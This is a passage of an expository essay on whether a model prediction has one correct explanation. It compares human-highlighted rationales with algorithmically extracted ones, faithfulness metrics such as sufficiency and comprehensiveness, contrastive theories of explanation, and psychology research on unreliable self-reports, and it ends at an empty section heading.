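# Human rationales and model explanations: does a prediction have one correct explanation to recover?

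## How rationales are collected and extracted

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a label or a score, such as "positive" or "four stars out of five." A *rationale* is a part of the input that serves to explain that label. People produce *human rationales* by highlighting words that support the label, while algorithms produce *extracted rationales* by searching for the part of the input that explains a model's prediction. Researchers in natural language processing often grade extracted rationales by how well they match human ones.

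Suppose a model predicts four stars for aroma from this beer review: "Deep amber, thin head. The smell is lovely, all caramel and toasted bread. A little watery." A person asked which part supports that score will probably mark the whole second sentence, while an extraction algorithm might return only "smell is lovely".

Both marks can be correct because they record different things. The person's mark records a reason that justifies the score, whether or not it caused any model to reach it. The algorithm's mark records that the model still gives a score close to four stars when it is fed only these three words. Replacing the model with a random number generator would make the algorithm's mark worthless without affecting the person's. The two marks can also differ in which words they include. If reviewers of amber ales usually like the smell and the model has learned this, "amber" may belong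 in the extracted rationale, though no sensible person would mark a colour as a reason for an aroma score.

### Marks as extra training data

Human rationales entered machine learning as a way to save annotators' time. A label alone doesn't show a learning algorithm which of the hundreds of words in a review are responsible for it. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that annotators also highlight the text that led them to choose the label. They used 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. One of the three researchers highlighted passages that supported the known label in 1,800 of the reviews, averaging about 8.5 passages per review. Under their guidelines, annotators were to mark words that indicated someone should see the film or avoid it, but did not need to mark every such word.

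For each highlighted passage they made a contrast copy of the review without that passage. They then trained a support vector machine, here a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, under one extra condition:

y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

Here x stands for the words of the original review, v for those of the contrast copy, w for the weights, and y for the label, +1 or −1. Deleting the passage must lower the correct label's score by at least μ points, although training lets some examples violate this condition for a penalty. With the largest training set, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

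The marks therefore indicated what a model should rely on, at a time when nobody was yet asking what existing models did rely on. The marks also varied between people. In a smaller trial with four annotators, the average ranged from about 5 passages per review to about 11. One annotator highlighted parts of four passages as support for an incorrect negative label, when another had marked the same passages as support for a positive one. A sentence that admits a film's flaws and then praises it can be used to support either label.

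Models are still being trained on human rationales. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained so that its attention, the weights by which a neural network mixes information from different words, lines up with the words people marked. Where several people marked the same text, their rationales are merged into a single reference that keeps each word at least half of them chose.

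### Rationales that nobody marked

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, dropped the human marks from training. They treated the rationale as a *latent variable*, a quantity that is missing from the training data and that the model must infer on the way to its prediction. They required the rationale to be short and coherent, and to suffice for the prediction without the rest of the text.

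One pass through the model goes like this:

1. A network called the *generator* reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. In the simpler version it treats the words separately once it has read the review. In the other version each choice depends on the earlier ones, so that the generator can favour phrases.
2. A random draw from these probabilities gives z, a string of ones and zeros with a one for each selected word.
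3. A second network, the *encoder*, receives only the selected words and predicts the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. Training computes a cost for the draw and adjusts both networks to bring the expected cost down.

The cost has three terms:

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared difference between the encoder's prediction and the reviewer's actual rating y. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it penalizes a scattered selection more than a continuous one.

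In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ at 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 for length and 2 × 0.0006 for the two switches, or 0.0021 in all. For three words scattered through the review, there are six switches and the penalty is 0.0045. The scattered words therefore give a lower total loss only if their squared error is lower by more than 0.0024, roughly the penalty for missing a rating by a quarter of a star. The researchers' choice of λ₁ and λ₂ thus partly determines the shape of an extracted rationale.

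Training such a model takes some care. A review of *l* words has 2ˡ possible selections, and the beer reviews averaged about 145 words, so nobody can add up the cost of every selection. The usual method of training neural networks, which follows the slope of the error, also breaks down at a hard yes-or-no choice. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, explains why: the slope of such a choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points. Lei and colleagues get round both problems by sampling. They draw a few selections, compute the cost of each, and estimate the slope for the generator's parameters θ as the average of

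cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

Following this estimate downhill makes expensive selections less probable relative to cheap ones.

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as words that are sufficient, meaning that they lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. However, their loss function compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating, and the encoder trains only on the selected words. Training therefore favors words from which this encoder can predict the rating correctly. This is close to preserving the full-text prediction, but a model that reads whole reviews might need other words.

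Lei and colleagues used human annotation only for testing. They trained on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate and their star ratings. The publishers of the corpus had also labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspect it covers, such as appearance or smell. Lei and colleagues measured precision, the share of extracted words that fall inside sentences about the right aspect. Their better version reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, while selecting between 7% and 14% of the text. A model that picked words by attention weight reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

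Those figures are good evidence that the extracted words were on topic. They are weaker evidence about reasons, because the labels say which sentence discusses the smell and nobody had marked the words that justify four stars. The authors had also prepared the ground. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer correlated at 63.5% on average, so praise for the taste helps to predict the score for smell. To keep this from confusing the model, they trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker. On the untouched data, words about taste might have been sufficient for a fair guess at the smell rating, and the precision test would have counted them as errors. (The corpus has a further problem: Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, leave it out of their review of 65 explanation datasets because of its retraction.)

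### A common reference for extracted rationales

By the end of the 2010s, research groups were testing extraction methods on different data with different measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into one format. The datasets cover film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, commonsense questions, logical relations between sentences, and reports of clinical trials. The original annotators had often stopped once they had marked enough evidence to support the label, so the team collected exhaustive annotations for some of the test documents.

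The benchmark's first group of scores measures overlap with the human rationale. In the beer review, the person marked nine words and the algorithm returned three of them.

- *Intersection over union* divides the shared words by all the words that either side chose: 3/9, or 0.33. ERASER counts a match only above 0.5, so this extraction is a miss.
- *Token F1* combines precision (all three extracted words lie in the person's sentence, so 1) with recall (three of the nine words came back, so 0.33). The result is 0.5.
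- For methods that give every word an importance score and select nothing, ERASER ranks the words, moves a cut-off down the ranking, and summarises precision and recall along the way as the *area under the precision-recall curve*.

The same three words would score 100% on the precision measure from the beer experiments. One extraction can therefore get a perfect mark, a half mark or a miss, depending only on how much of the person's sentence each measure requires. All of these measures use the person's passage as the target, which assumes that there is one correct explanation.

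DeYoung and colleagues use *encoder* for the part that selects words and *decoder* for the part that predicts, but in the 2016 design the encoder is the part that predicts. The names *selector* and *predictor* avoid this confusion.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

High overlap shows that an extracted rationale resembles what people would choose, but not that the model used those words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human labels can't measure faithfulness either, because they reflect people's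 ideas of what the model *should* do.

They support this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking explanations, so they follow the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its predictions. In a courtroom, however, a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

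A test of faithfulness therefore has to run the model. The usual method is *masking*, which replaces part of an input with a neutral value to imitate its absence and checks how the prediction changes. A blunter method is to delete the part outright. Zaidan and colleagues deleted passages from their contrast copies, and suggested putting a special placeholder word in the gap for systems that ungrammatical text might disrupt. Researchers have to choose what counts as neutral, and a model may react to the odd-looking gap as well as to the missing words.

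ERASER's second group of scores uses deletion. Write p(·) for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted on the full input x, and r for the rationale:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

A low sufficiency score is good, although the name suggests the opposite, because it means the prediction barely changes when the model sees only the rationale. For comprehensiveness, a high score is better, since it means that removing the rationale weakens the prediction.

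Suppose the beer model now classifies reviews as having good or bad aroma, and it gives "good" a probability of 0.90 on the full review. With only "smell is lovely" it gives 0.88, so the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, which is excellent. Without those three words it gives 0.70, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which is modest because caramel and toasted bread still support the prediction. The same formulas apply to the sentence that the person marked.

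| Rationale (invented figures) | p, rationale alone | p, rationale removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's three words | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Person's sentence | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The algorithm's explanation scores higher on the first measure and the person's on the second. The numbers in this example are made up, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing between the scores is not a neutral decision about measurement. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful should therefore specify whether they mean that it is enough to keep the prediction or that it is indispensable to it.

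Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after the supposedly important words are removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both scores to language models, treats this as a sign that the explanation may be unfaithful.

Human rationales also affect these scores. To test a method that only ranks words, DeYoung and colleagues cut the ranking off at the average length of the human rationales in that dataset, so the amount of text they remove depends on how much people highlighted. As a check, they also average the scores over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. They skip both scores for models whose predictor reads only the selected words, because they consider such models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg would reject that exemption because they hold that a claim of built-in interpretability needs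 the same testing as any other.

Rationales are still extracted both during and after training, though only extraction after training can explain a model that already exists. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train a selector and a predictor together and replace the unselected words with zeros. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) search for the best input mask for a trained classifier and fill the gaps with padding symbols.

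## What it means for a prediction to have one correct explanation

Scoring extracted words against one marked passage makes sense if each prediction has a *canonical explanation*, a single explanation that is correct whichever method, convention or person produces it. That assumption combines five premises:

1. A definite process produced the prediction.
2. The process relied on some parts of the input and not on others.
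3. Exactly one set of parts counts as the explanation.
4. Some method can find that set.
5. The set is also what a competent person would give as the reason.

The claim that the model must have used *something* supports only the start of this list. A few invented models of beer reviews show how each premise can hold while the next fails.

Suppose a model predicts "good aroma" for every review longer than 100 words. Its process is definite, but no word affects the prediction more than any other.

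A second model predicts "good" if the review contains "lovely" or "caramel", and ignores everything else. In a review that contains both, either word is enough for that prediction, and only deleting both changes it. The explanation could be "lovely", "caramel" or the pair, and even knowing the model's full rule doesn't settle which.

Researchers could define the explanation as the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction the same when all other words are removed. Suppose the rule now requires either "lovely" or both "caramel" and "toasted", and the review contains all three. The only smallest set is then "lovely". But a method that deletes words one at a time, as long as the prediction stays the same, may delete "lovely" first. It then ends with "caramel" and "toasted", because deleting either would change the prediction. Trying every subset would find the smallest set, but a long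 review has too many subsets to test.

Finally, suppose a model predicts "good aroma" whenever it finds the word "amber". Masking the words one by one would immediately reveal this explanation, but no competent person would give it. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that if a network's reasoning doesn't mirror human reasoning, people won't understand the rationales their method extracts from it.

### Where practice relies on a single answer

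*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which an extractor gives every word an importance score and the top few per cent become the rationale. The reference is a string of ones and zeros, usually one string per text. A ranking can put "lovely" and "caramel" together at the top or put one above the other, but it cannot show that either word alone would be enough for the model.

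Even human annotations can score poorly against a single human reference. Brinner and Zarrieß tested their method on film reviews that people had marked twice. The original marks cover 7.2% of the words on average, and the later, more exhaustive ones cover 31.4%. In a review with exactly those shares, the original marks could reach a token F1 of at most 0.37 against the later ones, even if the later marks included every word originally marked. Brinner and Zarrieß's algorithm averaged 0.473 against the later marks, with the help of a separate model that predicted how many words to select. An algorithm can therefore score higher on this measure than the original human annotations.

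UNIREX goes further and trains for agreement. It has a task model, which predicts the label, and an extractor, which scores the words. Training minimizes

loss = L_task + α_f · L_faith + α_p · L_plaus

where the two α's are weights that the researchers choose. L_task penalizes wrong labels. L_faith penalizes poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured on the correct label. L_plaus is high when the extractor's scores depart from the human marks.

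Selecting the top few per cent of words isn't differentiable, so the gradient of L_faith can't reach the extractor. When the two networks are separate, the human marks therefore train the extractor, and the extractor's selections train the task model to depend on the selected words. (In another version, the networks share a text encoder, which learns from all three loss terms.) Unlike an ordinary extraction method, which looks for an explanation of the model as it is, this training changes the model to fit the explanation.

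Joint training works fairly well. Chan and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They explained the ordinary classifier with *integrated gradients*, a method that computes importance from the slope of the model's output. Joint training with separate networks raised comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.319 and lowered sufficiency, where lower is better, from 0.258 to 0.167. Accuracy was 93.81% in both cases. The extracted words also matched the human marks closely.

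A side experiment bears more directly on whether a prediction has one correct explanation. Chan and colleagues trained the task model towards four different masks, including one that selected random words and one that selected exactly the words people had not marked.

| Mask used in training | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94.05 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
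| Human marks | 93.81 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Human marks reversed | 93.47 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.97 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

Accuracy barely changed, so models trained to rely on quite different words can fit the labels about equally well. The comprehensiveness scores for the human marks and their reverse are also too close to separate, given how much the results varied between runs. The experiment covers only one dataset, and the reversed mask did badly on sufficiency, so the model hadn't really learned to predict from the unmarked words alone. Still, the results suggest that when an explanation is both faithful and plausible after joint training, this is largely because of the training. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether an ordinary model had a human-like explanation to begin with.

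A human rationale and a model's explanation may also concern different labels. People usually mark reasons for the correct label, but the model may have predicted another. In a small study by Chan and colleagues, five people guessed a model's predictions from 50 sentences with highlighted words. One model, A2R+P, produced highlights that closely matched the human reference, yet people guessed its predictions correctly only 41.2% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The model often predicted the wrong label even though its highlights were good reasons for the right one.

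Brinner and Zarrieß also want rationales that are both faithful and human-like, but they don't change the trained classifier or use human annotations to find a mask. They add a preference for smooth masks, in which each word's weight carries over to its neighbours, because they assume people find connected passages easier to interpret. Without that preference, the score for matching whole human passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. Some of the resemblance to human rationales therefore came from the researchers' idea of what an explanation should look like.

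In Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, different methods also did best on the two aims for a single classifier. Their own method matched the human marks best, with a token F1 of 0.473. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and credits each with the change in the prediction, scored 0.428 but did best on both deletion scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.728 against 0.518. As they point out, this lead is unsurprising because Shapley sampling works much like the deletion scores themselves, but the similarity makes it harder to say which mask was the explanation.

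### Whether anyone holds the full assumption

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, study the written steps that a language model produces before its answer, and look for the smallest subset that preserves the prediction. They contrast this with human-rationale extraction and say their goal is "not to recover a canonical explanation". Later they say that they aren't looking for "a canonical human rationale" either. A canonical explanation and a canonical human rationale are different, since people could agree on one standard reason for a label while the model had several routes to it, or none that people would recognize. They don't cite anyone in either passage who has the goal they reject.

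The charge mostly doesn't apply to Lei and colleagues, who ask only for a short, sufficient text. They concede that what counts as a rationale may be ambiguous, and say they chose tasks where the ambiguity is small. But in their opening example, a review gives a beer five stars for its look, and they write that the model should identify "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale for that rating. In the same sentence, the reviewer also praises "a relatively brilliant finish", which is about looks too, and it isn't obvious why a model that picked those words instead would be wrong.

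Some extraction methods return several sufficient subsets for one input, which would be odd if only one could be correct. Returning a single subset doesn't prove that a method's designers believe only one is correct. Chowdhury and Manocha's algorithm returns one subset per trace, although they acknowledge that several may tie for smallest.

A benchmark with one reference mask penalizes a method for returning other words that preserve the prediction equally well. That penalty is justified as a measure of correctness only if the reference is the only right answer. Researchers can reply that overlap measures plausibility, and that ERASER measures faithfulness separately, with deletion scores. That is a good reply as long as nobody cites high overlap as evidence of what the model used.

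### Correct relative to a question

A more moderate position is that an explanation can be correct, but only as an answer to a particular question. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a statement that explains something in reply to one question can be useless in reply to another. His why-questions have three parts: a topic (the fact to explain), a *contrast class* (that fact and its alternatives), and a relevance relation (what sort of thing counts as an answer). *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that didn't come true the *foils* of the fact.

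Causes alone don't settle what explains an event. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. If the room always contains oxygen, oxygen can't explain why there was a fire today rather than no fire. The explanation also depends on the foil, which is the alternative being contrasted with what happened. In Khalifa's example, explaining why Jane did well in chemistry when John didn't takes a very different answer from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Tim Miller's 2019 survey of philosophy, psychology and the social sciences brought this idea to researchers in explainable AI. He found that people who ask why something happened typically want to know why it happened rather than something else.

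The earlier amber ale review, which calls the smell "lovely, all caramel and toasted bread" and the beer "a little watery", shows what this means for a rationale. Suppose a model adds up scores for overall ratings of two, four and five stars, then picks the rating with the highest total. Only two words in the review affect the result.

| | Two stars | Four stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
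| "lovely" | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| "watery" | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The model predicts four stars, but which words explain that depends on the alternative. "Lovely" alone explains why it predicts four stars rather than two, because it puts four ahead by 3 to 2, while "watery" alone doesn't. "Watery" alone explains why it predicts four rather than five, by 0 to −1, while "lovely" alone would leave five ahead by 4 to 3. Explaining four stars against both alternatives at once takes both words, because "lovely" by itself would earn five stars and "watery" by itself two. A person asked to justify four stars might never mention that the beer was watery unless someone asked why it didn't get five.

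Brinner and Zarrieß found the same thing with a real image classifier. When they scored masks by how well the correct class scored against the others, the mask for a picture of an animal kept only the head and tail, which distinguished it from other classes. When they relied mostly on the correct class's own score, the mask covered all the parts that indicated that class, except those that strongly indicated another.

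Philosophers disagree about how much explanation depends on contrasts. Gijsbers (2018) distinguishes explaining a single fact from explaining a contrast between that fact and a set of incompatible alternatives. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" should be equivalent when properly understood. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that the context selects. The dispute matters less for a classifier because its list of labels supplies the alternatives. "Why four stars?" can mean "why four rather than any other rating?", and people can still ask narrower questions about fewer alternatives.

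Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more worrying objection, that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict relevance relations. Without a restriction, someone could make almost anything an explanation by choosing a convenient notion of relevance. Extraction methods are partly protected from this objection because researchers can specify a test and run the model. Once they have asked which words are enough to put four stars ahead of two, "amber" is a wrong answer for the model in the table.

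Fixing the contrast sometimes leaves no explanation in everyday life. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses Lipton's example of paresis, a form of paralysis. Only people with syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones has it rather than Brown, who also had syphilis. Tests of sufficiency avoid this problem because the complete input always preserves its own prediction. Chowdhury and Manocha prove that at least one smallest sufficient subset therefore exists.

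They can still have too many answers. If "caramel" had the same scores as "lovely" in the table, the totals would be 2, 6 and 5. The model would still predict four stars, and "watery" would still be the only minimal answer to why it isn't five. But "lovely" and "caramel" would each be enough to put four stars ahead of two, so the question of why the model predicts four rather than two would have two answers under the same test.

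Changing the test can give a single explanation for one question but still leave more than one for another. The only minimal set of words whose deletion would make two stars overtake four is "lovely" and "caramel" together. But in the original table, deleting either "lovely" or "watery" is enough to change the model's rating.

Researchers can always force a single answer by adding rules, such as preferring the shortest subset and breaking ties by position in the text. Chowdhury and Manocha's algorithm does something similar when it breaks ties between deletions by the order of the steps. Under a rule that favours earlier words, "lovely" would be chosen over "caramel" because the reviewer typed it first. Such a rule is a harmless way to pick one answer, but a canonical explanation was supposed to be correct whichever rule is used.

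## What human rationales record

Suppose someone labels the aroma in the amber ale review as good and highlights "smell is lovely". Her highlight could be evidence of what caused her judgement, of a reason that supports the label, or of how she understood the annotation instructions.

Within one review, the text that caused an annotator's judgement, the best reason for the label and the text she marks can all differ. For example, an annotator who loves amber ales might decide on "good" when she reads "amber", the second word, so that word caused her judgement. She still highlights the sentence about the smell because she knows it is the best reason for the label. Whether she marks "lovely", "smell is lovely" or the whole sentence may depend on whether the instructions mention words or phrases.

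Researchers would need a different experiment for each possibility. To look for causes, they could delete "amber" and see whether readers like her still choose "good". To assess the reason, they could ask other people whether the highlighted words support the label. To measure the effect of the instructions, they could reword them and keep the review the same.

Many datasets of rationales can't show why annotators chose a label, because the annotators didn't choose it. As Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) point out in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, researchers typically give annotators the correct label and ask for a rationale to go with it. Zaidan and colleagues did this too.

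### Explaining one's own judgements

Even when annotators choose the label themselves, their highlights may not show how they decided. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and instead explain them using general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a judgement.

One of their experiments comes very close to testing a rationale. They gave 152 psychology students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract. For others, the researchers deleted a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Neither deletion changed the average rating of emotional impact by as much as 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who read the crib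 passage said it increased the impact.

This is the same kind of test as comprehensiveness, applied to people. The students would presumably have highlighted the crib passage, although deleting it made almost no difference on average. The passage may still have affected some of them, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect as the others reported, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what makes a story sad.

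In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

People can also give true and sensible reasons that leave out the cause. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

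Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that people can report an influence accurately when it is easy to notice and is a plausible cause. "Lovely" in a short beer review meets both conditions, so rationales for simple reviews may be among the more trustworthy reports. "Amber" meets them less clearly, so the reader who was swayed by it may not report its influence accurately.

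Other replies are more favourable to self-reports. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they work, but often infer an answer when asked later for their reasons. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly concludes from this literature that verbal reports are useful data only under assumptions about how people produced them. By that standard, a highlight added after the label is weaker evidence about the decision than a remark made while reading. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study are mistaken about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

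Group averages also can't show which individuals gave a wrong explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

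Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those that did just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

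Some participants cited features that only the face swapped in for the one they chose had, so those features can't have caused the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice survived. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar result with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

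These experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation isn't enough to establish what caused a choice, though they don't show that people's ordinary explanations are false. They also don't test whether the reasons people give are good. Someone who praises the dark hair of a woman they had rejected may still be naming a good reason to find her attractive. Likewise, "smell is lovely" supports a good aroma score whatever led the annotator to choose that score.

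### Enough evidence or all of it

The kind of reason a highlight records depends on what the researchers asked for. Tan (2022) notes in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that "why does this text have this label?" is too open a question for annotators, so researchers replace it with narrower ones. For reviews labelled positive or negative, Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film. Another project with the same labels asked for *all* words that reflected the sentiment. A fact-checking project asked annotators to consider whether the selected sentences alone would give them a strong reason to believe the claim.

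In the beer review, "smell is lovely" is enough to show that the aroma is good, and arguably so is "caramel and toasted bread". Two careful people asked for enough evidence can therefore choose phrases with no words in common. If they are asked for all the evidence, both should mark both phrases. In a longer review with five such phrases, any one of them would be equally good as enough evidence, but it would be only a fraction of all the evidence.

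A third option is to mark every word whose removal would make you less confident in the label. Someone who took this literally might mark very little in the beer review, because removing either phrase leaves the other to support the label.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the instructions given to annotators matter. They paid three people to annotate each of 100 short film-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset under each of seven sets of instructions. Four sets combined "word" or "part" with "support" or "critical for predicting". One used the removal test, and two added examples of either short or long highlights.

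Chiang and Lee then compared the annotators' marks with the words that extraction methods had picked using a trained classifier. The scores below are Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For each excerpt, they kept each method's highest score against the three annotators.

| Instructions | Share of words people marked | κ, plain gradient | κ, integrated gradients |
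|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the label | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Examples of short highlights | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Examples of long highlights | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

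People marked more than twice as much text after seeing long examples as under the removal test. The instructions also changed which extraction method looked better. Integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient method under the removal test but worse when annotators had seen long examples. The classifier and importance scores stayed the same throughout, although Chiang and Lee adjusted the number of extracted words to match the length of the human marks. With only 100 excerpts, the smaller gaps may be noise, but results for integrated gradients ranged from 0.34 to 0.47.

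Recruitment also affected the quality of the annotations. Chiang and Lee hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks where each worker has an approval rate based on past jobs. On a set of commonsense questions, workers with approval rates above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their annotations, even though the instructions said that the researchers would reject such answers. For workers with approval rates above 95%, the share was about 1.7%. Some of the highly rated workers still marked only the first word, or scattered words like "the" and "is". Chiang and Lee eventually chose their annotators by hand after a trial task.

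A larger experiment suggests that small changes in the wording of instructions don't matter much. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 people label and annotate the same ten film reviews under six sets of instructions. The typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instructions, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Participants highlighted much the same words whether they were told to mark the "most important" words or "ALL" of them.

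The highlighting tool had a larger effect. With identical instructions, the typical participant marked 14.2% of the words when they could drag the cursor across a phrase, but only 5.7% when they had to click each word separately. How much people mark therefore depends on how tiring the marking is, as well as on what they consider evidence.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Chiang and Lee found no clear pattern among their four loosely worded instructions either. Their annotators' marks changed most when the instructions included a definite test or examples, and none of Sullivan and colleagues' six wordings included a removal test. Annotators apparently don't read "all" as literally as researchers intend. That makes it hard to say why ERASER's annotators marked so much more of the film reviews than the original annotators did. The request for exhaustive marks probably contributed,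 but Chiang and Lee report that the published description omits the precise instructions, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Disagreement between people who chose the same label

Sullivan and colleagues also measured how much people agreed when they used the same instructions and tool. They used Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and works for any number of people. Participants agreed unanimously on the label for six of the ten reviews, and α was at least 0.8 for the other four. For the highlighted words, α averaged about 0.3. People disagreed most on long reviews and on those that mostly summarised the plot.

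Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether people's backgrounds explain some of this variation. They recruited six groups online, from the United States and elsewhere, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and by whether people identified as Black, Latino or White. The 744 annotators left after exclusions chose their own labels before marking the supporting words. The researchers compared only texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, so that disagreements about the label would not affect the comparison.

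| Dataset | Texts with the same label | Token F1 between pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent (customer reviews) | 209 | 0.60–0.67 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 152 | 0.52–0.64 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 161 | 0.41–0.52 |

Agreement was lowest on the commonsense questions. One was where you would find people standing in a line outside, and "bus depot" was among the possible answers. Someone who chose that answer might highlight "people standing", "a line outside" or both, and none of these is clearly a mistake.

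The differences between groups were fairly small. When the researchers compared each group's marks with marks drawn at random from the others, average token F1 ranged only from 0.54 to 0.58. Each text had just one annotator per group, so a difference between two groups on any text is also a difference between two individuals. Most of the disagreement seems to come from something other than age and ethnicity, though both may well influence what people highlight.

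The researchers then extracted rationales from 16 language models and compared them with each group's marks. On the sentiment datasets, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, although young White annotators were an exception on SST-2. With one of the two extraction methods, token F1 averaged 0.29 over the 16 models, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. If a benchmark used only one group's marks, a model's score would therefore depend somewhat on which group it was.

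### Combining several people's marks

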